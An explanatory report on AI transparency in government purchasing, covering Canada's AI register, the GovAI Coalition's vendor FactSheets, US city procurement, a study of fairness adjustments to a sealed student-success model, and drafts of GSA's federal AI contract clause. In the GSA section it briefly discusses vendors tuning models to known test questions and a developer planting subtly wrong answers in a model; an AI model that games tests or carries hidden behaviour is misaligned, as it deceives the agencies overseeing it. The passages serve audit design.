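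Outside vendors developed 38 per cent of the systems in the Canadian register, and Microsoft alone accounted for 46 of them. Naming the vendor lets Canadians see how much their government depends on one company, but not how well any of the 46 systems works. Das and colleagues found that some entries for vendor-built tools, including one that detects prohibited items for the air transport security authority, barely described the data or the users. They allow that some of this vagueness may be deliberate for security reasons, but ask whether the staff who use such tools know much more.

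An agency can publish only what it knows, so if it never asked how a vendor trained a model, it can leave the field blank without breaking any promise of confidentiality. The EU's rights assessment has the same weakness, because the agency must judge possible harm partly from the provider's instructions. The Act does require those instructions to cover accuracy, known risks and oversight, and regulators can demand the full technical file. In limited circumstances they can also demand the source code, which they must keep confidential.

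There is little sign so far that these schemes have changed what vendors build. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* told advertising companies that compliance with the Canadian directive "may soon become table stakes" for anyone selling automated tools to the government, but this was a trade association's forecast and named no product that had been redesigned. The Canadian questionnaire now includes a question about who developed and configured a system, so an agency at least has to find out whom to question.

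### Whether the duties reward paperwork

Das and colleagues object that a register can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". They argue that Canada's entries present AI as a reliable tool and include little about how staff interpret its results, what training they get or what they do when it is wrong. Someone harmed by a system can learn from the register that it exists, but not how to contest what it did.

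The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promised an AI register with information on how each model was trained, how departments look for bias and how they measure success. For the first version, officials compiled data they already had and asked departments to verify it. Das and colleagues describe fields that include capabilities, data sources and results, but none for training methods or bias tests. The government has marked the commitment as complete.

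In December 2024 The Guardian reported that Britain's welfare department had found signs of bias in software that flags advance-payment claims for investigation. The results differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a charity, had obtained the department's internal analysis through a freedom of information request. A completed transparency record would have helped the charity know what to ask for, but it might not have included the figures. The department said that a person always makes the final decision, but a form can record such a safeguard without anyone checking how well it works.

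Still, the objection is weaker because the alternative to a thin register is not a thorough inspection. Before these registers existed, researchers often had to find out that a system existed before they could request documents about it. Das and colleagues could count the blank data fields and Microsoft's 46 systems because the government had published a list. A short entry also costs much less than a lawsuit like *Bauserman*.

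A published assessment can also help people challenge a government decision in court. In Houston, the school district's own documents undercut its defence. If a Canadian department writes in its assessment that an officer reviews every claim, a refused applicant's lawyer can ask for the logs and check how long each review took.

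## What vendors tell American cities about their systems

An American city that buys AI usually has no equivalent of Canada's impact questionnaire, so what it knows about a product depends largely on what it asks the vendor and how the vendor answers. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 open-records requests with state and local agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, to learn what policy choices the software contained and how well it worked. The agencies generally had no information on what data the vendor had used to develop the program or which facts about a person went into a prediction. Trade-secret claims blocked some requests, but Brauneis and Goodman did not consider them the biggest obstacle. Often an agency had no document to release, because nobody had written one or the vendor had never handed it over.

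Those requests came after the purchase, when a vendor has little reason to answer new questions. Some governments now try to ask before they buy.

### The GovAI FactSheet

In 2023 a group of American state and local governments founded the GovAI Coalition to share practical tools for governing AI. The coalition now includes more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about what a product is for, how the vendor trained and tested it, and how well it performs. The coalition keeps a searchable register of completed forms, and in practice a vendor has to submit one to join. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

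Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the forms on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, where 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information. Two researchers scored each answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

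Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, such as processing building permits or spotting urban blight, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the top one. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. The table has examples of answers at each score.

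| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor of an object-detection system said it had collected its datasets with "proprietary methods" | A chatbot vendor said that internal tests and customer feedback showed high accuracy |
| 2 | The vendor of a chatbot for residents said it used pages from its government customers' websites | Another chatbot vendor reported 79.5 per cent precision but not how it had tested the product |
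| 3 | The vendor of a writing assistant said it used a random, de-identified sample of text from free accounts | None |

An accuracy figure can be of little use without details of the test behind it. One vendor reported 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppose a chatbot vendor reached that figure with a test of 100 questions, in which the chatbot correctly answered 78 of 80 about opening hours but only 12 of 20 about benefits. Its accuracy on benefits would be 60 per cent. In a city where half the questions concern benefits, it would answer about 79 per cent of all questions correctly. No vendor in the study had tested its product on a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products either.

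Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 per cent. That figure helps a manager who has to justify the cost, but not an official who has to know whether the reports are correct. Houston's school district got into trouble because it could not verify its vendor's scores, and most of these forms would not have enabled it to.

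### Why vendors wrote so little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote for a government could become public. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning competitors could get the answers through the Freedom of Information Act or a similar state law. Another described its methods as "our edge". Vendors were especially reluctant to reveal their prompts, fine-tuning methods and the rules of thumb built into their products, because a rival might use these to copy the products. Small companies without a legal department worried most. Open-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, but the vendor often has to claim the exemption and defend it.

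The duty to release public records, which companies do not have, unintentionally gives vendors a reason to tell cities less than they tell private customers. A bank can sign a confidentiality agreement and read a vendor's test reports in private, but a city may have to release the same reports to anyone who asks. The interviews do not show how often vendors hold back for this reason, since the researchers did not compare what the same vendors told private customers.

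Fear of competitors explains some omissions better than others. A rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company fine-tunes its model, but little from an error rate. A poor error rate could still lose the vendor a sale, and many vendors treated the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition had encouraged this by making its register a marketplace, where the form may be the first thing a customer sees about a product. Some buyers also wanted a sales document. A finance specialist in one city did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

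Other vendors said they could not answer. Many of them build their products on an LLM from another company, which does not tell them what data it used or how it licensed that data. This reasonably explains blank answers about training data, and some people in the study suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form so that vendors could at least name the one they used. It is a poor explanation for missing test results, because a company selling a permit-application chatbot can ask it 500 questions about permits and count the mistakes, whoever built the underlying model.

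### Whether a thin form still helps

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely on the forms to judge quality, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. But they argue that even a vague answer can start a useful conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An official can then ask who does the reviewing, what they look at and how often they overrule the system. Another vendor wrote that poor results depended on how the customer used the product, which gives the city a reason to describe its plans and ask again.

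A privacy specialist in a large city recalled a vendor that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted the city not to use them against it. Several vendors also thought openness helped them win government work in the long run. If these accounts are right, a city that penalizes every weak answer on a demanding form could get more careful wording and less information.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than the evidence about the gaps. It comes from interviews, and nobody followed the forms through to a signed contract to see whether the missing results ever arrived. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more sympathetic to the form. A good conversation between a vendor and an official doesn't inform the public unless somebody writes the answers down. The researchers recommend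 adding independent audits, trial runs and exchanges between governments that have bought the same product.

All 39 forms came from vendors willing to complete one, and the vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees. The results therefore reveal little about large suppliers, or about small ones that ignored the coalition. Vendors that never completed a form may have more to hide, may be too well known to need the publicity, or may give their customers better information in private, and the scores don't show which is most common.

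### Purchases that skip negotiation

A form or contract clause can work only if somebody presents it to the vendor before the purchase. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and found that cities often acquire AI without this step. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on what they could buy.

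A full tender lets officials ask every bidder about training data, score the answers, and write audit rights into the contract. The GovAI Coalition offers an addendum for this purpose, which requires a vendor to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities preferred to choose the terms that mattered most to them.

Cities do not require a tender for purchases below a certain price. The limit varies by city, and employees who stay under it can often pay with a government purchasing card. A procurement director told the researchers that cities set these limits to focus on the riskiest projects, which they identify by price. This is reasonable for most goods, since holding a tender for inexpensive items such as pencils would cost more than the items themselves.

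The price of an AI system is a bad guide to its risks. Suppose a city must hold a tender for any purchase over $10,000. It would need one to buy $60,000 worth of office chairs, but not for a housing office to subscribe to a $480-a-year AI notetaker and use it in meetings with tenants. The employee who sets up the notetaker accepts the vendor's terms on a web page, and those terms may let the vendor train its models on the recordings.

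In some cities, nobody even regards free tools as purchases. An IT director described an employee who had used a free transcription tool that did not properly obtain people's consent to the collection of their data. The director worried that such tools could expose residents' information and confidential city business, which the vendor might use to improve its models. Johnson and colleagues mention a much larger donation, the predictive policing software that Palantir gave New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". In Germany, by contrast, police paid for Palantir's software, and the argument was over the statute that allowed them to use it.

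Cities can also use a contract that another government has already negotiated with the vendor, a practice known as piggybacking. This saves time, but the second city often does not renegotiate the terms. If the first city did not ask for audit rights, cities that adopt its contract unchanged will lack them too. A large city that negotiates well might also considerably improve the terms that smaller cities get.

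In the first two cases, and often in the third, the city accepts terms it did not negotiate. For a small subscription or a free tool, these are normally the vendor's standard terms of use, written for all its customers rather than for a body that has to explain decisions or answer records requests. The vendor does not have to refuse an audit clause, because the city never proposed one.

AI can also enter a city through an existing contract. Vendors added AI features to software that cities had bought for other purposes, and sometimes would not let the cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because officials were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Others could not easily switch off new features in software that their offices depended on every day. Cities could not have asked about these features in the original tender, however thorough it was, because the features did not yet exist.

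Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal tender process. The interviews make that plausible, but they don't provide a full count of the cities' AI systems. Some employees did not know about AI their own colleagues were using, so the cities themselves could hardly have provided one.

Three of the seven cities tried to close the gap with a separate AI review by IT staff, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. This review works best where every acquisition passes through one office. One large city sent even donations through a central procurement review. In another, departments could buy what they liked below the limit, and the IT office might find out only afterwards. The review also needs trained people. Some cities sort products by risk first, so that harmless tools get quick approval and staff can focus on those that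 could affect people's rights or safety.

### When a city asks and the vendor refuses

Employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors, even when asked in time, cited intellectual property and declined to complete a FactSheet or answer questions in a tender. Vendors refused to say whether the training data included copyrighted material, whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate a product was for different demographic groups. Some would not give a city access to data they had collected on its own employees or residents. One contract limited the city to five phone calls for support.

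Some vendors did cooperate. A vendor of autonomous drones told a city about conditions in which its technology was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to avoid flying the drones in those conditions. But city employees had many more stories about vendors that would not cooperate. They often felt they had little leverage, because the city needed the product more than the vendor needed one city's business. A federal agency can hope to impose its own terms on a supplier, but a city may have to accept a standard contract or go without the product.

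A city's ability to refuse a purchase also depended on who had authority inside it. In one city, council policy made AI reviews compulsory. When a vendor told the city's chief data officer that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Nobody reported that the vendor then changed the product or published the figures. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. A vendor that can expect this has little reason to disclose more next time.

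Cities were also in a weaker position because they often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and several employees regretted the terms only after problems appeared. Some had tried to negotiate an indemnity beforehand, for example by asking whether the vendor would pay if someone sued over bias. But officials can negotiate only over risks they can foresee. In one city that bought a chatbot, the vendor did not mention that it might give residents false information, and nobody at the city knew to ask.

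Officials did not always know what to do with vendors' answers, so more disclosure would not have solved every problem. A privacy manager who received a technical measure of a model's fit could not tell whether the value was good. Existing guidance leaves each city to decide how many errors it will tolerate. Several employees wanted fixed thresholds or an outside body to certify products.

The researchers also found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. All the accounts came from city employees, so the vendors could not explain why they had refused or say whether a request was reasonable. The GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024, halfway through the interviews, and some of these cities may have more experience by now.

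### Whether cities now learn more

Buyers now ask better questions, and at least some vendors answer them. Brauneis and Goodman mostly found agencies without the relevant records, whereas a member of the GovAI Coalition can start with 23 questions that others have written. Seventeen of the 39 forms gave partial or substantive information about training data. If a citizen requests a completed form and finds an evasive answer, they still learn that the city bought the product without knowing more.

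It is less clear that vendors reveal more than they used to. The two sets of results are hard to compare, because the earlier records requests went to agencies that had not volunteered, while the vendors in the later study had. Many of the later forms also describe chatbots, permit tools and other office software rather than programs that estimate whether a person will commit a crime. But even with willing vendors and questions prepared in advance, more than half the FactSheet forms contained no performance results.

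### Testing and correcting a system from outside

If a vendor doesn't provide evaluation results, a city can try to evaluate the system itself. One of the seven cities had bought a gunshot detection system from a vendor that supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so officials devised their own measures and monitored the system. Another official preferred in-house evaluation because a vendor can choose which results to report. But many interviewees thought testing was the vendor's job, and some doubted that their city had the staff to do it.

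Finding an error is easier than correcting it when the vendor controls the model. In *Fairness Theatre* (September 2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues tested how much a buyer can repair by adjusting only the results. They worked with a public college in Ontario that uses software it bought to predict which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The software selects its own algorithm, which college staff cannot change, and they see little of how it prepares the data.

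Because the researchers could not experiment on the live system, they built a model of the same general type from the college's records on 168,550 students. They treated it as if a vendor had denied them access to its internals, and tried six published methods for making predictions fairer without that access. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of the training data.

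If the system wrongly predicts that a student will succeed, no adviser calls the student. If it flags a student who is doing well, it wastes an adviser's time and may make the student feel singled out. The table shows how four of the methods changed predictions for domestic and international students. "Missed" is the share of students who were predicted to succeed but did not.

| Adjustment | Domestic: predicted to succeed | International: predicted to succeed | Domestic: missed | International: missed |
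|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| New cut-off for everyone | 79.4% | 91.6% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Change borderline cases to favour the smaller group | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Correct suspected bias against the smaller group | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Aim for equal rates in both groups | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two bias-correction methods widened the gap they were supposed to close. As the researchers had set them up, both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for a larger share of them than of other students. The bias correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the system then missed more than three quarters of the international students who needed help.

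The last method in the table brought the two groups close together, but only by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Three of the six methods changed no predictions for at least one of the three characteristics the researchers examined: age, gender and residency.

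McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve a figure on a dashboard while the mistakes students experience stay the same or get worse. In their clearest example, one method almost eliminated the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised successful students. It did so by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men. A college that monitored only the gap would not see this increase.

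Access to the model might not have solved the problem. Suppose 90 of 100 international students finish and 70 of 100 domestic students do. A perfect model would predict success for exactly those students, and the college could make the two numbers equal only by introducing mistakes. A vendor with full access to its own model would face the same conflict. The researchers did not test what the college could have achieved with an open model, so their results show that these repairs failed, but not that the sealed model was always the reason. They also could not check whether the replica makes the same mistakes as the vendor's live system.

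The buyer could correct one of the failures. When the researchers set the method for borderline cases to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap between domestic and international students fell from about 16 percentage points to 8.6. However, the share of struggling domestic students the system missed rose from 44 to 50 per cent. The college is better placed than the vendor to decide whether that is an improvement, because it knows its students and how many of them its advisers can see.

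Adjusting the results cannot fix other faults. The replica learned from records that put students who ran out of money, transferred or failed their courses into a single category. No change to the scores can separate these students, although the college should respond differently to one who needs a grant and one who needs a tutor. The college defined the categories itself, so secrecy did not cause this problem, but correcting it would require retraining the model.

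McConvey and colleagues want contracts to include a demographic breakdown of the training data, regular audits and a right to have the model retrained. The seven cities' experience suggests that many local buyers would struggle to get such terms. A buyer that keeps good records can do more on its own. The college eventually learns which students finished, so it can count the system's mistakes without asking the vendor. A city with a chatbot can do the same only if it saves residents' questions and has someone check the chatbot's answers.

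## The US federal contract clause for AI, from draft to final text

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US federal government can use, has enough buying power to write its own terms, whereas a city that wants one chatbot often has to accept the vendor's. In 2026, GSA published two drafts and a final version of a clause for AI purchases, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. The first draft would have let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose and banned all foreign components. GSA dropped both provisions in June after vendors objected, but the final text gave agencies a broader right to suspend a model.

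Many federal agencies buy software through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of long-term contracts with terms negotiated in advance. Agencies place orders under these contracts, and GSA can amend them all together. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to every existing and new schedule contract through one "mass modification". The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA also intends to use the clause in its other government-wide contracts.

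### The memoranda and the order behind the clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues instructions that agencies must follow. In March 2024, its memorandum M-24-10 required them to adopt safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. M-24-18, issued that autumn, covered AI purchases. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

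M-25-21 and M-25-22 kept much of the structure of the memoranda they replaced. If an agency uses AI as a principal basis for refusing someone a benefit, for example, M-25-21 treats that use as high-impact. The agency must test the system first, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and normally offer a way to appeal. Its chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and favour American AI. Both memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so an agency can demand a vendor's test results only if the contract entitles it to them.

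In July 2025 President Trump added a political aim with the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments that the user did not ask for and cannot readily see. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing such judgments, for instance by releasing its evaluations or the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question). The order directs OMB to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights where practicable.

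OMB implemented the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the memorandum's transparency, documentation and disclosure requirements for contractors. GSA therefore had to write a clause that served several purposes, only some of which concerned whether an agency could explain its decisions.

### Three versions in seven months

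GSA published the first version of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that this was soon after the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". GSA gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in its next update, Refresh 31. After industry objected, GSA removed the clause from that update and extended the comment deadline to 3 April, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

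GSA published the second version on 17 June. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether GSA would go through formal rulemaking or issue a deviation, an approved departure from its own regulation. GSA chose the deviation in late September, so the clause could take effect before formal rulemaking began. GSA (2026) had explained in April that deviations could add language required by an executive order or OMB memorandum.

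Contracting officers could use the final text immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) adds in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a report for the news site FedScoop, that officers may also amend existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on 6 November, as part of Refresh 34. Zava (2026) noted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause was still a deviation at the end of November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

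GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions. A dash in the table below means that Crowell & Moring (for the June draft) or FedScoop (for the final text) did not describe a change on that point.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | — |
| American AI | No foreign systems or components | "Maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign parts allowed | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for open models |
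| Trade secrets | Documents on logic and parameters, with no stated exception for trade secrets | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets | — |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | — | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | — | Within 7 days, for material changes |
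| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Flow-down | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate clauses for four kinds of company | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open models | No exception | Incidental open-source components allowed | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
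| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no limit | Only after written notice and a chance to fix the fault; capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the order |

### What vendors gained

The March licence would have limited a vendor's power to restrict how agencies used its product. It would also have barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but exempted the vendor from having to retrain the model or alter its weights. An LLM may refuse because a separate filter blocks the request, because its instructions forbid the task, or because of its training. A vendor could have complied by removing the filter and changing the instructions, but the model might still have refused because of its training, despite the agency's legal right to an answer.

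The June draft limited the licence to what each contract or order covers, and to commercially available features needed for that work. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed this limit and the wording that preserved contractors' ownership of their intellectual property. The change gave vendors more room to restrict how agencies use their products, since an agency could no longer claim a general right to every lawful use.

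Crowell & Moring regard the trade-secret exception as a response to industry concerns too. In March, GSA asked for documents showing how a system makes decisions, what parameters it operates with and what biases its vendor knows of. It promised to keep them confidential unless a specific legal requirement forced disclosure. Under the June exception, a vendor could still have to explain its tests and known faults but could withhold its source code and weights. An auditor can rarely tell from an LLM's billions of weights why it gave a particular answer, so losing access to them would matter less for that purpose than for an agency's search for hidden behaviour planted in the model.

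Vendors also won protections before termination. Under the March draft, if an agency ended a contract because a model broke the unbiased AI principles, the vendor had to pay the agency's reasonable costs of removing it. The draft set no limit on those costs and gave vendors no time to fix the problem, although the executive order it was supposed to implement called for "a reasonable period to cure". The June draft added that period and required the government to explain the basis for its finding. Crowell & Moring call these changes "contractor due-process protections", and they resemble what *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave welfare recipients. The March text gave no similar right to notice to a person whose benefit claim was refused with the AI's help, so that person would have had to rely on other law and on OMB's appeal requirement.

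Suppose an agency terminates a $2 million order and spends $800,000 on removing the model and moving to another one. Under the final cap, the vendor owes at most $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000. The cap makes the risk easier for a small vendor to price. But it covers only the agency's removal costs, so it would not settle who pays people harmed by the software, which was the main dispute in Michigan.

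### Who should answer for somebody else's model

The most difficult argument concerned flow-down, the terms that the main contractor must impose on its subcontractors. Different companies may train a government chatbot's model, host it, connect it to agency files and sell the finished service. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for all of them. In June GSA instead wrote a separate clause for each role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these clauses would apply to companies that might not be party to the main contract.

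That was awkward for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A contractor might run such a model on its own servers without dealing with the developer, which would see no government data and have no contract in which to accept the clause. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia told GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia warned that the June wording would shut publishers of open-weight models out of federal work because they could not meet the terms. PSC made a similar objection.

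Palantir sells a platform on which customers can use other companies' models. It called the idea that it should be responsible for models it did not control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". It wanted GSA to withdraw the clause and disputed the agency's authority to make a government-wide rule. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft was also worried about its position as a supplier of other developers' open models.

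Each company had a point, but if an agency excused the developer because it never sees the data, and the platform because it did not build the model, nobody would be responsible when the model failed. GSA mostly followed Nvidia's principle. It dropped the four roles and now requires contractors to pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data and carry out work such as developing, deploying or monitoring the LLM. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. That contractor must use "best efforts" when it vets and oversees its subcontractors, and report a material violation within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

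The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a non-profit association whose members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts, wanted more relief than that. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), members said they could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral, stop its developer from having staff review content, or force the developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps. Small vendors described the same difficulty to the GovAI Coalition, and it is a reasonable concern for a reseller. A contractor can still test the finished product and choose a developer that offers better terms.

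### A small reward for open training data

The final text treats fully open models differently from open-weight models. A fully open model's architecture, parameters, code and training data are all available for inspection. An open-weight model's parameters are publicly released without the corresponding training code and data. The main contractor does not have to pass on requirements about foreign origin and control to suppliers of fully open models or of other open-source components, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models.

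Most of the well-known downloadable models, including those from Meta and DeepSeek, have open weights in this sense. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models published with their training data. More than 230 companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to protect open-weight models, which they described as ones anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". The exception therefore covers fewer models than the companies had asked the government to protect.

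The distinction makes some sense for security. If a foreign developer trained a model to give subtly wrong answers about one subject, an auditor with the training data could search it for the examples responsible, while an auditor with only the weights would have to guess which questions would expose the fault. The exception also gives developers a modest reason to publish more, which is unusual in a clause that otherwise mostly imposes requirements on contractors. But publishing training data could expose a company to copyright claims and help its competitors, and few companies would accept those risks for a simpler chain of federal subcontracts.

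### What an agency can test

The testing right does the most to make a purchased model auditable. In the March version, GSA required vendors to provide an interface that let the government automatically run its own questions on the system its employees actually used. The government owned the questions and results and did not have to show them to the vendor. Keeping the questions secret is useful because a vendor that knows them can prepare the model for them without improving it elsewhere.

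A benefits agency could write 1,000 questions based on the eligibility rules and have its lawyers settle the right answers. Suppose the current model gets 30 wrong, 5 of them about disability claims, and its successor gets 25 wrong, 15 of them about disability claims. The vendor could truthfully advertise a better average score, but the agency would see that the new version is worse for one of its most vulnerable groups. Few of the cities in earlier interviews had the staff to do this, but a federal agency can spread the cost over far more users, and several agencies could share a set of questions.

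An agency can compare a new model with the old one only if it has access to both at the same time. GSA's March draft called for vendors to make a reasonable effort to provide access to a new model for at least 30 days before retiring the old one, or at least 15 days if the new model was a minor version. Zava, who advises private companies to copy the idea, confirms that the final clause still combines notice of changes, access to the new model, and testing by the buyer.

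Under the March text, an American agency that disliked a new version of a model could complain, suspend its use or buy something else, but it had no right to keep the old version beyond the trial period. This is weaker than the French rule, which requires the authority to approve changes to an algorithm that makes decisions on its own.

The duty to report weakened safeguards has a gap as well. Under the March draft, a vendor had seven days to report a change that materially increased bias or weakened the model's protections, counted from when the vendor identified it. If a vendor updates its model on 1 November, notices on 20 November that it has become less truthful about medical questions, and tells the agency on 27 November, it has met the deadline, even though the agency's staff have relied on the worse version for almost four weeks. A vendor that never tests for such a decline may have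 nothing to report. The final text narrowed the duty to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform less well. Regular testing by the agency protects it better than the notice does.

### Whether the agency could explain one decision

To defend a particular decision, an agency has to show what happened in that case, not just cite an error rate. GSA tried to help in its March draft by requiring a summary of the steps between question and answer, the reason the system chose one model over another, and links to the sources it consulted, with the relevant excerpts. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement was still objecting to the requirement for intermediate steps.

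The source links would probably be more valuable than the summary. An official who opens a link can see if the model mistakenly relied on last year's income limit. The summary may not reflect how the model produced the result, which is true of any reason an LLM writes. Vendors also object to detailed records of intermediate steps because they can help a rival train a competing model.

Two of the data rules in the March draft conflicted. One required tools that let agencies keep detailed records of how the system processed their data. The other told vendors to delete government data and any customised model when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. Deletion protects confidential files, but if an agency had a model adapted to its casework, changed vendors, and then faced a lawsuit over a decision from two years before, nobody might be able to run the case again. An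 agency that uses such a model for decisions about individuals should tell the vendor not to delete the model or data before the contract expires. The 2023 text of Canada's directive avoided the problem for proprietary software by requiring departments to keep every released version.

The final clause covers only products whose LLM functions are a material feature, such as chatbots, AI agents and writing tools. Its title changed in June from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data within Large Language Model" systems (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It would not cover a rule-based fraud program like MiDAS or a fixed statistical model like the one that scored Houston's teachers, even if a federal agency bought it. The clause therefore excludes the software that led to most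 of the important court cases, and agencies have to negotiate audit rights for that software separately under the OMB memoranda.

On the other hand, the final text covers office software that the June draft might have missed. GSA's June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors. The final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools if the AI is a material feature and government data passes through it. American cities had complained to researchers about AI features appearing in software they already owned, and this change addresses a version of that problem.

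### Control over use

The clearest gain in buyer control is that an agency can now suspend a model at any time, without first proving a fault. Until June it could suspend one only until the vendor had fixed its performance. If residents report that a chatbot is misstating a filing deadline, officials can now switch it off that afternoon and investigate afterwards. Having this power does not ensure that an agency will use it. Michigan's agency took nearly two years to turn off automatic fraud findings, although it could have done so all along.

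The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. A federal employee who sets up an account therefore cannot sign away the agency's rights, though a city employee with a purchasing card might sign away the city's. Vendors may not use government data to train models for other customers. The March draft added a requirement that vendors let agencies export their data, including conversation histories, in open formats, which would make it easier to switch vendors.

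An agency can use any of these powers without knowing how a model works. That makes them easier to obtain than disclosure, and perhaps more useful to a buyer that mainly wants to avoid being locked in. They are less helpful to a citizen who wants to know why an official followed the model's advice.

### Ideology, secrecy and American suppliers

Vendors and civil-liberties groups objected to the unbiased AI principles. The March draft required a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. GSA removed the example in June but kept the principles. EFF, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology named the principles as a main concern in a joint letter. In the final text, GSA replaced most of the principles' language with "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate,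 objective and open about uncertainty.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the revision with "Hallelujah" and thought it showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But GSA could not discard the executive order, and vendors must still provide documents and test methods related to the principles when an agency asks. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term not defined in the passages of the clause that FedScoop quotes.

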